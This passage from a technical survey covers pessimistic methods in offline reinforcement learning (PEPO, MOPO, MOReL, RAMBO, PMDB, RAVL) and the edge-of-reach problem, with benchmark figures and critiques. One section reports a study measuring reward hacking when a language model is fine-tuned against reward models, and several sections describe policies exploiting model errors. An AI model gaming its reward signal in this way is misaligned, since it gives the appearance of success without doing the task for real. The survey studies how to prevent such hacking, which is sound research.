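*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* applies the minimum without a separate reward model. Its method, PEPO, builds on *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. PEPO splits the preference data into separate parts and trains one version of the language model on each. It then adjusts the versions' probabilities to make them comparable, takes the lowest one for each answer, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

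Suppose two versions give three possible answers these probabilities, with no adjustment needed:

| Answer | Version 1 | Version 2 | Minimum | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

Version 2 alone would most often give answer C, but the combined policy favours A, which has a high probability under both versions. To sample from the combined policy, PEPO can draw an answer from version 1 and accept it with a probability equal to the lower of the two versions' probabilities for that answer, divided by version 1's. For example, it would accept answer B a quarter of the time. When the versions disagree strongly, PEPO rejects most draws, which makes sampling slow. The larger experiments therefore used a faster approximation that takes the minimum for one word or word fragment at a time.

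Training each version on separate data makes the versions' sampling errors more independent than using different random seeds would, but each version learns from less data. For problems with finitely many prompts and answers, the paper proves that the data need to cover only the policy that PEPO has to match. The required number of versions grows with the logarithm of the number of prompts and answers. Even with one prompt, 1,000 possible answers and 95% confidence, the formula requires 59 versions.

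The experiments used far fewer versions. Ordinary DPO improved for a few rounds and then deteriorated, while PEPO held steady with two or three versions. At its best point, PEPO beat the original model on 76.1% of prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 70.7% for χ²PO, another pessimistic method. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, PEPO reached 87.2% and χ²PO 82.8%. With more versions, performance fell on two of the models, which the paper attributes to the smaller datasets.

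PEPO's guarantee assumes that the preferences reflect the true reward apart from random variation. Splitting the data can't remove a bias that appears in every part of it, such as a general preference for confident answers. The ensemble members also start from the same language model, so they can share its errors.

### Pessimism's Paradox

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that conservative offline training can make later reward hacking worse. Their conservatism is a different kind of pessimism from the minimum rule. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model with DPO at three settings of β, which controls how closely the model stays to its original behaviour. They then fine-tuned each version on maths problems using the mean score of three reward models, whose disagreement they measured but didn't penalize.

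They measured hacking as the gap between the reward-model score and the true accuracy, each divided by its starting value, and summed the positive part of this gap over training. The total rose from 31.1 at the lowest β to 43.0 and then 145.8 at the highest.

This is weak evidence for a paradox. It rests on three values of β, and the gap was negative for most of training. By the paper's definition, a negative gap means true accuracy had grown more than the reward-model score, relative to their starting values, which is the opposite of hacking. At the lowest β the gap reached about −3 million, which could result from dividing by a starting accuracy of almost zero. The experiment also raised the online phase's penalty for changing the policy as β increased, so it doesn't isolate the effect of offline training.

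Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β makes the model's answers less varied and therefore easier to push towards the reward models' blind spots. But their measure of variety was nearly the same in all three versions, between 0.81 and 0.82. In their proof, variety also grows with β, which contradicts the proposition it is meant to support. The reward models did disagree more at higher β, with an average standard deviation of 2.09 compared with 1.80 at the lowest setting. The study didn't test whether taking the minimum of their scores would have reduced the hacking.

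## Pessimism over learned dynamics models

An agent that learns from rollouts generated by a learned dynamics model can be pessimistic by lowering the predicted rewards, ending rollouts early, or planning for the least favourable of several dynamics models.

### How a policy exploits a model

Suppose a warehouse robot's model is right about 99 junctions out of 100. At the remaining junction, it wrongly predicts that a left turn leads straight to the loading dock. A policy chosen without the model would rarely make that turn, but a policy trained in the model learns to head for it from all over the warehouse, because the model predicts the highest reward for trips through that junction. This is called *model exploitation*, and it makes a model's average accuracy a poor guide to how the trained policy will perform.

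MBPO, the model-based algorithm that several offline methods build on, limits the effect of model error by keeping rollouts short. It starts each rollout from a stored state, follows the current policy for a few steps in the learned model, and trains SAC on a mixture of real and generated experience. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) reports that MBPO worked surprisingly well offline with no further safeguard. On data collected while training a HalfCheetah agent to a mediocre level, MBPO scored 47.3 and SAC without a model scored −2.4.

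In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies in a learned model without safeguards and tracked their return in the real simulator. The policies often did as well as the best model-free offline methods of the time. But on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, performance fell sharply after a few hundred policy updates, which suggests that the policies had begun to exploit the model.

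### MOPO: a charge for uncertain steps

MOPO adds a penalty to MBPO. It works as follows:

1. It trains seven networks on the logged transitions and keeps the five that predict held-out transitions best. Each network predicts the next state and reward as a bell curve, with a mean and a spread.
2. It starts a rollout from a logged state, and the current policy chooses an action.
3. It picks one network at random and draws the next state and reward from that network's prediction.
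4. It subtracts λu(s, a) from the reward, where u is an estimate of the model's uncertainty and λ is the penalty weight.
5. It continues for a set number of steps (one or five in the D4RL tests) and stores the results.
6. It trains the policy with SAC on batches that are 5% logged and 95% imagined.

The uncertainty estimate is the largest spread that any network predicts:

u(s, a) = max(‖Σ₁(s, a)‖, …, ‖Σ_N(s, a)‖)

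Here Σᵢ is the spread that network i predicts for the outcome of action a in state s.

MOPO uses a worst-member penalty, not a minimum over values. It never estimates a policy's return under each model, so it can't value the policy by the lowest return. The only minimum over values is SAC's usual minimum over its two critics.

MOPO's penalty doesn't measure disagreement between the networks either. If one network predicts that the ramp leads to the dock and another that it ends at the gate, the penalty is still small when both predict a very small spread. The penalty can also be large when the networks agree, for example when they all correctly predict the same wide range of delays in an aisle that a forklift sometimes blocks.

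The return guarantee starts from an exact formula for how much the model overstates a policy's return:

return in the model − true return = γ · (discounted sum of G(s, a) over the steps of the imagined trip)

G(s, a) is the average true value of the next state that the model predicts, minus the average true value of the next state that really follows. A wrong prediction therefore matters only if it changes the value of what comes next. The agent can't compute G, because it doesn't know the true values. Yu and colleagues replace it with an upper bound, a constant c times the model's prediction error, and set λ = γc. They then assume that u is at least as large as the prediction error for every state and action. Under that assumption, the penalized return is never above the true return, and the learned policy π̂ satisfies

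J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π) for every policy π

where J is the true return and U(π) is the discounted total of u along π's imagined trips. This is the general argument for lower bounds again, with a gap of at most 2λU(π).

The theoretical weight λ can be very large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values can reach 100, so c is 100 and λ is 99. A prediction error of 0.01, measured as a difference in probability, then reduces the reward by 0.99 per step, nearly the largest possible reward. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their practical estimate of u has no theoretical guarantee, and they choose λ by experiment.

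### What the penalty contributed

Yu and colleagues tested whether the penalty helps an agent go beyond its data by building two tasks that require different behaviour from that in the logs. In one, the data come from a HalfCheetah agent that learned to run, but the new reward also encourages jumping. In the other, a four-legged Ant that learned to run straight ahead has to run at a 30-degree angle. The table shows average returns over six runs. The "mixed" datasets record an agent's training up to a mediocre level.

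| Penalty | HalfCheetah, mixed | Walker2d, mixed | HalfCheetah, jump | Ant, angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement between members | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| True prediction error | 6,984 | – | 3,819 | – |

On the mixed HalfCheetah data, removing the penalty made no difference to the average return. On the two new tasks, removing it greatly reduced performance, although the jumping results varied widely between runs. The penalty let the agent move safely beyond the logged data and exceed the return of the best logged episode on both tasks (1,809 for jumping and 2,312 for the angled run).

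MOPO's ability to generalize beyond the logged data was limited. When the Ant had to run at 60 degrees, MOPO's return fell to 841, less than half that of the best logged episode, and at 90 degrees it was negative.

Using the worst member seems to matter little. In a separate three-run test on the jumping task, using the average predicted spread gave a return of 4,166, and using the largest gave 4,141. Even using the true prediction error brought only a modest gain on one task and none on the other. That may be because the size of an error doesn't determine its effect on the return, as the formula for G shows.

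### A penalty that is too low, adequate or too high

Suppose the robot can choose between its usual route, a rarely used side aisle and the ramp. The model is nearly right about the side aisle and badly wrong about the ramp. The last three rows show the return in the model minus λ times the total uncertainty.

| | Usual route | Side aisle | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Return in the model | 10 | 12.5 | 16 |
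| Total uncertainty | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| Score with λ = 0.5 | 9.9 | 12.0 | **13.5** |
| Score with λ = 2 | 9.6 | **10.5** | 6.0 |
| Score with λ = 5 | **9.0** | 7.5 | −9.0 |

With λ = 0.5, the robot exploits the model's error and drives up the ramp. With λ = 2, it finds the better aisle. With λ = 5, it is too pessimistic and avoids the side aisle as well as the ramp. Any λ between about 0.9 and 3.1 gives the right choice.

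The ramp's score is a true lower bound only if λ is at least 3.2. At that weight, the usual route already scores slightly higher than the side aisle, so the weight that satisfies the theory is slightly too cautious to produce the best decision.

The right range for λ depends on the uncertainty estimate. If another estimator gave values twice as large, every limit would halve, and λ = 2 would be too high. If the networks shared the error about the ramp and its uncertainty were only 1, no λ would make the robot choose the side aisle, because the ramp would always score higher. The robot would choose the ramp when λ is below 7.5 and its usual route when λ is above 7.5.

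### MOReL: ending the imagined trip

Kidambi and colleagues use a threshold instead of a gradual charge. MOReL trains four networks and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions:

disagreement(s, a) = max over i and j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

where fᵢ(s, a) is the next state that network i predicts. If the disagreement is above the threshold, the imagined agent moves to an extra state called HALT. It can't leave, and in the theoretical version it receives the lowest possible reward at every step from then on. The practical version ends the rollout and gives one large negative reward. Below the threshold, the agent receives the normal reward with no penalty at all.

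The cost of this design depends on when a policy first enters the region that MOReL treats as unknown. Apart from errors in the starting states and in the known region, the pessimistic return falls short of the true return by at most

2R · E[γᵀ] / (1 − γ)

where rewards lie between −R and R, and T is the number of steps before the policy first enters the unknown region in the real environment. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the possible shortfall is 181 if that happens after 10 steps, 73 after 100 and 1.3 after 500. Returns range from −100 to 100, so an early encounter can make a good policy look almost worthless.

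A gradual penalty allows brief risks more readily than termination does. If a model rollout passes through one uncertain transition and returns to states the data covers well, MOPO reduces the reward for that transition and continues the rollout. MOReL ends the rollout, so the agent never learns what it could have earned afterwards. Kidambi and colleagues also point out that the model may be accurate in places MOReL treats as unknown, because the "unknown" label reflects only what the agent can verify.

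On 12 D4RL datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6, but this gap is not good evidence that ending rollouts where the model is uncertain works better than penalizing the reward there. MOReL used a later version of the datasets that contained better behaviour, and the two methods also train their policies differently. Kidambi and colleagues also adjusted MOReL's threshold for each dataset and chose settings by running policies in the real simulator.

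### How much depends on the settings

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) studied these choices together. They first checked how well different uncertainty measures track the model's true error. In one test, they trained models on one dataset and evaluated them on other datasets from the same task. In the other, they trained policies in the model without a penalty, kept the policies whose returns the model overstated most, and replayed their imagined steps in the real simulator. The second test covers the errors that pessimism is supposed to catch. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the measure ranks the errors perfectly.

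| Uncertainty measure | HalfCheetah, other data | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, other data | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise difference (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

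The ensemble standard deviation combines each member's predicted spread with the differences between the members' average predictions. It did slightly better than both worst-case measures throughout. On HalfCheetah, all three became noticeably less reliable when a policy was exploiting the model.

Large errors tended to come in spikes, after which a rollout could return to accurate predictions. The measures were good at finding these spikes. The standard deviation ranked a step from the worst 10% of errors above a step from the rest about 90% of the time. It was less good at picking out the steps farthest from the logged data, which it ranked above other steps 79% of the time. This is partly an advantage for an agent that has to improve on its data, because the model can be accurate far from the data and a blanket penalty on distance would discourage the agent from going there.

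The worst-case measures, like a minimum, become more extreme as the ensemble grows, so adding members also requires adjusting λ. The standard deviation changed much less. Adding members sometimes improved the correlation with true error and sometimes reduced it, and no single ensemble size was best.

Lu and colleagues then searched for the best uncertainty measure, weight, rollout length and ensemble size for each dataset. The table compares four of these results with their rerun of MOPO at its original settings.

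| Dataset | Original λ and rollout length | Score | Tuned λ and rollout length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 1, 5 steps | 24.9 | 39.1, 43 steps | 105.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 5, 5 steps | 17.3 | 37.3, 42 steps | 69.3 |
| Walker2d, medium | 5, 5 steps | −0.1 | 5.3, 14 steps | 79.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 1, 1 step | 46.5 | 5.9, 6 steps | 45.7 |

The first row is the most informative because the search kept MOPO's uncertainty measure and changed only numerical settings, including the ensemble size (from 7 to 12). Long rollouts let the policy train on states that it would reach, but they also expose it to more model errors, so they need a larger penalty. MOPO's original search had mostly tried only 1 and 5 for both the rollout length and the penalty weight.

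Across 12 datasets, tuning raised the average score from 34.2 to 65.2, about the same as MOReL's, but this tuning relied on the simulator. A more realistic test used the ensemble standard deviation, 20-step rollouts and an automatic rule for adjusting λ, with the same settings on every dataset. It averaged 49.0, 43% better than MOPO.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

MOPO and MOReL can both penalize uncertainty about the next state even when it makes no difference to the return. Suppose the robot's models disagree about whether a move will take it to the left or right side of a wide aisle. Both methods may penalize the move, although the robot reaches the dock equally fast from either side. Comparing returns instead of next-state predictions avoids this problem.

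Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, apply the minimum to returns directly. Their method chooses the policy that solves

max over policies π of min over models P in M of J(π, P)

J(π, P) is the return of π if model P is correct, and M is the set of plausible models. To build M, the method finds the model that best fits the logs, then keeps every candidate whose predictions are close to that model's on average over the logged states and actions. It excludes a model in which the usual aisle is blocked, because that model contradicts the logs. M can include both models in which the ramp leads to the dock and models in which it ends at the gate, so taking the minimum over M gives the ramp the value it would have if it ended at the gate.

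If the true model is in M, the minimum can't exceed the true return, and the lower-bound argument applies. Uehara and Sun prove that, with high probability, the loss relative to any covered policy is at most a constant times

√(C · ln(|M₀|/δ) / n) / (1 − γ)²

where n is the number of logged transitions, |M₀| is the number of candidates before the logs rule any out, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Because of the logarithm, a very large set of candidates costs little.

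C is a less strict measure of coverage than the one based on visit frequencies. It is the largest ratio, over all candidate models, of the average squared error where the policy goes to the average squared error on the logged data. If every candidate makes equivalent predictions for two mirror-image aisles, a model that is wrong about one is equally wrong about the other, so logs from one aisle help to cover both. The guarantee requires the true model to be among the candidates, so this only helps if the aisles really are alike.

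The formula doesn't provide a practical way to find the worst model. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, approximate it by training the model against the policy. RAMBO first fits an ensemble of networks to the data in the usual way and then alternates between two updates. It trains the policy with SAC on logged transitions and short imagined rollouts, and it trains the model to reduce

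λ · (the policy's value in the model) − (average log-probability of the logged outcomes)

The first term makes the model unfavourable to the current policy, while the second keeps it accurate on the data. Suppose the model gives the ramp an even chance of leading to the dock, worth 10, or the gate, worth 0, so the ramp's value is 5. The update makes outcomes worth less than 5 more likely and better ones less likely. No logged trip used the ramp, so the second term doesn't directly oppose this change. It does oppose such a change in an aisle that logged trips used, because a more pessimistic prediction there would fit the logs worse.

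RAMBO therefore needs no uncertainty estimate. It uses an ensemble as its model but doesn't take a minimum over the members. Its pessimism builds gradually because the model starts as an ordinary fit to the data. In a small single-decision test, Rigter and colleagues found that this made the policy less likely to get stuck in a local optimum than a method pessimistic from the start.

RAMBO averaged 68.9 on 12 locomotion datasets, compared with 57.9 without adversarial training. For some datasets, though, the best of the three settings Rigter and colleagues tried had λ = 0, which means no adversary. When they chose among the settings without using the simulator, the average was 65.5. RAMBO did worse on high-quality data. It scored 83.3 on the medium-expert hopper data, where behavior cloning scored 111.9. On AntMaze it averaged only 11, compared with 63 for IQL, which uses no model. Rigter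 and colleagues suggest that model-based methods are too aggressive there and run into walls.

### A new model at every step

Uehara and Sun's adversary must choose one model for the whole plan. An adversary that can switch models at every step is more pessimistic, as with any step-by-step minimum, but its choice can be computed within an ordinary Bellman target.

Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, use such an adversary but weaken it. At each step, their algorithm (PMDB) draws N models at random from a pool, ranks them by the expected value of the next state, and uses the k-th lowest:

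Q(s, a) = r + γ · E[k-th lowest of the N expected next-state values]

The average is over the random draws. When N = k = 1, there is no adversary, and the agent averages over its models. The experiments used N = 10 and k = 2.

Guo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to planning with one set of adjusted weights on the models. If a fraction F of the models give a lower next-state value than some model does, that model's weight is multiplied by a factor proportional to

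F^(k−1) · (1 − F)^(N−k)

For N = 10 and k = 2, the factor is largest about a ninth of the way up from the worst model. For a model in the middle, it is about 5% of that maximum. The agent therefore concentrates on bad predictions without depending on the single worst one.

They also prove that the estimated value of a policy rises with k and falls with N. The table shows how k affects scores on the D4RL medium datasets with N = 10. "Predicted" is the score in the pessimistic model, and "actual" is the score in the real simulator.

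| k | Hopper, predicted | Hopper, actual | Walker2d, predicted | Walker2d, actual | HalfCheetah, predicted | HalfCheetah, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6 | 106.2 | 33.3 | 82.6 | 63.1 | 70.7 |
| 2 | 105.2 | 106.8 | 77.2 | 94.2 | 67.3 | 75.6 |
| 3 | 106.6 | 90.8 | 82.5 | 105.1 | 70.1 | 77.3 |

The predicted scores rise with k in all three tasks, as the theorem suggests, but the actual scores don't have to rise with them. On Walker2d, the strict minimum was far too pessimistic, and relaxing it raised the actual score by more than 22 points. On Hopper, going from k = 2 to k = 3 lowered the actual score by 16 points, and the prediction rose above the actual score, so it was no longer a lower bound.

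PMDB averaged 88.2 across all 18 locomotion datasets with the same N and k, while EDAC had averaged 85.2 with settings chosen for each dataset. On the medium HalfCheetah dataset, PMDB scored 75.6, well above the 45.0 of the best logged episode.

### Averaging the k lowest models

Lin and colleagues call their weighted average over the k lowest models *posterior hybrid Bayesian belief* (PhyB). It gives model i a weight proportional to

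exp(−qᵢ/T)

where qᵢ is the expected next-state value under that model, and T determines how quickly the weights fall as the value rises. Suppose four models value what follows a move onto the ramp at 3, 6, 9 and 14, and T = 3. The result is 3 with k = 1, 3.8 with k = 2, 4.3 with k = 3 and 4.4 with k = 4. The value rises with k, as their monotonicity theorem requires, but the highest prediction has hardly any influence.

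In the PhyB experiments, replacing the average over the lowest k models with a single model from that group reduced the score from 109.4 to 97.6 on the medium hopper data and from 95.5 to 81.3 on the medium Walker2d data. With N = 10 and k = 5 on all 18 datasets, PhyB averaged 91.0, slightly ahead of PMDB.

Lin and colleagues also varied N and k on the medium-expert datasets. On Hopper, with ten models, the score rose from 112.8 with k = 4 to 119.4 with k = 8. With five models and k = 5, it was 119.9. They present this as agreement with their theorem, but the theorem concerns value estimates rather than a policy's actual return. Guo and colleagues' Hopper results showed the opposite trend. Less pessimism may have been safe in Lin and colleagues' experiments because the medium-expert data include expert behaviour.

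In another test, the agent had to sell a currency before a deadline while the exchange rate moved at random. PhyB scored 101.6, RAMBO 99.6, PMDB 85.5 and MOPO 64.7. MOPO's penalty treats random movements in the rate as uncertainty, which could explain its low score. But the comparison doesn't establish this, because COMBO, which lowers value estimates directly and doesn't measure uncertainty, scored only 55.0.

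## What happens when the dynamics model is perfect

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the learned dynamics model with a perfect one, the benchmark's own simulator. Most of the agents then failed, which shows that model errors are not the only problem for agents that learn from rollouts.

### The true-dynamics test

The agents otherwise trained as before, using SAC on short rollouts from logged states. The test used MOBILE, which was one of the best model-based methods at the time and penalizes steps where the ensemble's models lead to different Bellman targets. The true dynamics give only one prediction per step, so this penalty is zero, as the penalties in MOPO and MOReL would be.

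The table shows MOBILE's average scores over six runs, with the learned model and then with the true dynamics.

| Task | Medium | Mixed | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 → 72.2 | 71.7 → 72.2 | 108.2 → 84.9 |
| Hopper | 106.6 → 17.2 | 103.9 → 71.5 | 112.6 → 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 → 7.2 | 89.9 → 7.9 | 115.2 → 7.7 |

The average over the nine datasets fell from 96.7 to 38.5. Scores fell least on HalfCheetah, as they did when Fujimoto and colleagues removed the minimum from TD3. With the true dynamics, the paper reports identical means and spreads for the medium and mixed HalfCheetah datasets, so one of those entries may be a copying error.

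The swap both improves the model and removes the penalty, but it still fairly tests the usual reason for the penalty, that the model might be wrong. Sims and colleagues also tried intermediate models, blending the learned model's predictions with the true ones on the medium-expert Walker2d data. MOPO failed as the blend became more accurate, even though they retuned its penalty weight, trying values up to 200.

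### States that are never trained

Suppose the warehouse robot trains on two-step rollouts in a perfect simulator. Its logs go no further than a junction. From there it can reach a side aisle in one step and a storage yard in two. The yard is worth 5, neither move earns a reward, and γ is 0.9, so the aisle is worth 4.5. Training can go wrong as follows:

1. A rollout takes the robot from the junction to the aisle and then to the yard, where it stops. The trip isn't over, because only the limit on rollout length ended it. The target for the last move therefore includes the critic's value for the yard.
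2. The algorithm stores two transitions, one starting at the junction and one starting in the aisle. It trains the critic only at the start of each transition, so it never trains the yard's value.
3. The critic happens to value the yard at 14. The target for the move from the aisle is then 12.6, and this error carries over to the junction.
4. The actor shifts towards moves that lead to the yard. More rollouts end there, and more targets include its value.
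5. The critic is a single network, so raising its value for the aisle can also raise its value for the yard. That raises the next target.

Sims and colleagues call the yard an *edge-of-reach state*, because a rollout can reach it only at its last step, whatever the policy. Generating more rollouts doesn't help, because they all start from the same logged states and have the same length. The simulator would correctly predict every move out of the yard, but rollouts end before the robot can try one.

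The last step in the list, feedback through the Bellman target, can make values grow without limit. If each round's increase is 4% larger than the one before, the increases are about 50 times as large after 100 rounds. Layer normalization weakens this feedback. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) also attribute the drift of untrained values to the weights shared by all states.

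Short rollouts make the problem worse. Sims and colleagues show that an error of ε in the value of the final state contributes γᵏε to the estimate at the start of a k-step rollout. With γ = 0.99, about 95% of the error survives five steps, but less than 1% survives 500. Designers keep rollouts short to limit model error, but this makes the estimate depend more on the critic's value for the final state. Park, Park and colleagues describe the same trade-off in *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*.

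MOPO's guarantee doesn't cover this failure because it assumes the agent can evaluate policies on full-length rollouts in the model. Sims and colleagues conclude that every method with a dynamics penalty would fail under the true dynamics, because the methods all follow the same procedure without their penalties. This conclusion is too strong for MOReL, which can use rollouts of up to 500 steps, as Ni and colleagues point out.

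Skipping the final update doesn't solve the problem on its own. *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (2024) stops a rollout when the policy strays too far from the data, and does not update the value of the action at which it stopped. In the warehouse, this would keep the yard's value out of the targets. But the problem would move back one step, because the aisle would then be the last state whose value enters a target, and no transition would train it.

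### Correcting 0.4% of the states

To test the explanation directly, Sims and colleagues built a task in which the state is a point on a plane and the action is the distance to move in each direction. Rollouts started at random points in a square and lasted 10 steps, while a full episode lasted 30 steps. The agent trained on the true dynamics, so the shortened rollouts were the only difference from online learning.

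The agent improved for about 25 rounds of training, then began moving toward places it had not visited. After about 160 rounds, it was reaching edge-of-reach states. Its value estimates grew without limit and its performance collapsed. The final policy led it toward an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the rewards.

The researchers then repeated the training with the correct values inserted at edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states encountered, and the agent learned the task. This is the most direct evidence for the explanation, because the intervention changed only those values. The experiment doesn't show how often such states cause trouble in other tasks, since the researchers designed this one to contain them.

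### A minimum over critics instead of a model penalty

In practice, an agent can't look up the correct values, but it can detect when its estimates are uncertain, because critics that have never trained on the yard are likely to disagree about it. Sims and colleagues' method, *Reach-Aware Value Learning* (RAVL), removes the dynamics penalty and trains several critics on SAC-N's shared minimum target, with EDAC's diversity term added. If four critics value the yard at 14, 9, 6 and 3, the target for the move from the aisle is 2.7 instead of 12.6, and the robot has no reason to go there. In the task on the plane, the critics disagreed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and RAVL did about as well as the agent with the corrected values.

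Taking the minimum over the critics restricts the policy less with a perfect dynamics model than with logged data alone. SAC-N and EDAC train their critics on logged actions but evaluate them on the policy's actions, so the critics can disagree wherever the policy departs from the logs. In a model rollout, the policy chooses both the actions the critics train on and the actions they are evaluated on. Suppose the logged steering action at some junction is always 0.3 and the policy chooses 0.6. The dynamics model predicts the outcome and all the critics train on it, so their estimates move closer together and the penalty shrinks. The penalty stays large mainly at the states where rollouts end.

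The next table shows RAVL's scores with the learned model and then with the true dynamics.

| Task | Medium | Mixed | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 78.7 → 76.4 | 74.9 → 77.3 | 102.1 → 109.3 |
| Hopper | 90.6 → 101.6 | 103.1 → 101.1 | 110.1 → 107.2 |
| Walker2d | 86.3 → 101.2 | 83.0 → 86.4 | 115.5 → 103.5 |

RAVL's average rose slightly, from 93.8 to 96.0, while MOBILE's collapsed. However, the researchers retuned RAVL's diversity weight for the true dynamics, whereas MOBILE had no penalty left to tune.

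With learned models, RAVL averaged 77.3 on 12 datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 76.0 for EDAC. It took about 70% less time to train than MOBILE on most datasets. The freedom to depart from the logged data seems to have helped on HalfCheetah, where RAVL beat EDAC by about 13 points on both the medium and the mixed data. But generated experience was not always an advantage, since on the medium Hopper data RAVL scored 90.6 and EDAC scored 101.6.

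RAVL also needs some tuning. Changing the diversity weight by a factor of 100 lowered the score on the medium HalfCheetah data from 78.7 to 72.1 and raised the score on the mixed data from 61.7 to 74.9.

RAVL can be over-pessimistic too. If the yard were worth 12, RAVL's critics might still value it at 3, and the robot would avoid it even though longer rollouts in the simulator would show its true value.

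### Did earlier penalties work for a different reason?

Sims and colleagues argue that penalties such as MOPO's worked on D4RL mainly because they happened to keep agents away from edge-of-reach states. Dynamics models tend to be less certain far from the data, which is also where rollouts are likely to reach states that no transition starts from.

Their best evidence on the benchmark itself comes from the rewards. Without a penalty, an agent trained on a learned Walker2d model reached value estimates above 10 billion. The model's rewards averaged only 3.96 per step, the same as under the true dynamics. With γ = 0.99, earning that reward forever is worth about 400. Value estimates that high would require rewards of around 100 million per step. Inflated rewards therefore can't explain the estimates, and neither can wrong predictions of the next state, because those would also have to lead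 to enormous rewards.

Model errors could still do harm once the explosion had stopped. For example, a model that wrongly predicts an open gate at the top of the ramp can mislead the robot without predicting any unusual reward.

The evidence that MOPO's penalty targets the same states as RAVL's is weaker. Sims and colleagues found that the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the variance of RAVL's critics was 0.49 on the mixed Hopper data, 0.43 on the medium-expert Walker2d data and 0.27 on the medium HalfCheetah data. Even at 0.49, one quantity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Both could also rise with distance from the data without having the same effect on the policy. Lu and colleagues had also found that MOPO's penalty tracks true model error fairly well, so it measures what its designers intended, even if it helps for a different reason.

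Ni and colleagues provide the closest thing to a replication. Their agent has no uncertainty penalty and ends a rollout when the models disagree by more than a set limit. The average score on 12 locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 with the highest limit to 22.5 with the lowest, and the failed agents greatly overestimated their values. If model error were the main problem, lowering the limit should have helped, because it makes rollouts shorter and keeps them where the model is more reliable. Ni and colleagues didn't retune the other settings for short rollouts, which may have exaggerated the drop.

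Another of their results suggests that dynamics penalties do more than counter errors in the final state's value. With the highest limit, rollouts often lasted hundreds of steps, so those errors mattered much less. Adding a penalty for model disagreement still raised the score on the medium Hopper data from 54.2 to 105.8. This gain was not typical, since no penalty weight raised the average over the 12 datasets by more than 0.3 points. *ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses rollouts as long as a full episode and, according to Ni and colleagues, also combines them with an uncertainty penalty.

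Sims and colleagues acknowledge that learned models are unusually accurate on the main benchmarks, which makes edge-of-reach states the dominant problem there. Model errors may matter more on other tasks. In tests by Jackson and colleagues, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth out of ten algorithms on any dataset outside locomotion, and they failed to beat imitating the data.

Inaccurate models are one possible reason for the weak results. Another is that researchers had developed these methods on locomotion tasks, so their settings may not have suited other tasks. Jackson and colleagues also kept MOPO's dynamics model and replaced the algorithm that learns from its rollouts with ReBRAC, which penalizes departures from logged actions. The combination beat all three model-based methods on six of nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the rest. At least part of the weakness therefore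 lay in how the agents learned from the rollouts. These tests didn't include RAVL.

The new interpretation has not become standard. *MAC-v2* (Park and Levine, 2026) still describes exploitation of model errors as the problem that such methods address, and lists Sims and colleagues' work among the uncertainty penalties designed to prevent it.

### What each kind of disagreement can detect

Disagreement among dynamics models suggests that the data are insufficient to determine what happens next, while disagreement among critics suggests that training hasn't yet determined the value of a state or action. Either kind of disagreement can occur without the other.

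Suppose one model predicts that the ramp leads to the dock, which is worth 10, and another predicts that it ends at the gate, which is worth 0. If rollouts use the two models equally often, every critic trains on the same mixture of outcomes and learns a value of about 5. The critics' minimum is therefore also about 5, although the ramp's true value is 0. The table compares this case with two others.

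| Error | Do the models disagree? | Do the critics disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| The models make different predictions about the ramp, and rollouts use both | Yes | Often not |
| The model is perfect, but no transition starts in the yard | No | Usually |
| All models wrongly predict an open gate, and rollouts pass through it | No | Often not |

A penalty that uses value estimates can still miss states the critic was not trained on. *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning* (2024) distinguishes penalties for uncertain dynamics from penalties for uncertain values, and puts MOBILE in the second group. MOBILE compares Bellman targets, but these differ only because the models' predictions differ. When the models agree, the penalty is zero, even if the critic's value for the next state is arbitrary.

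An agent can use both safeguards. On V-D4RL, a benchmark in which the agent learns from images, Sims and colleagues added a minimum over five critics to an existing algorithm and kept its penalty for model disagreement, because performance was worse without the penalty. The average score over eight datasets rose only from 35.5 to 37.6. The gains came mainly on the medium and medium-expert data, which probably cover fewer states and so leave more edge-of-reach states. The added minimum lowered the score on the two mixed datasets.

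## Alternatives to avoiding unfamiliar actions

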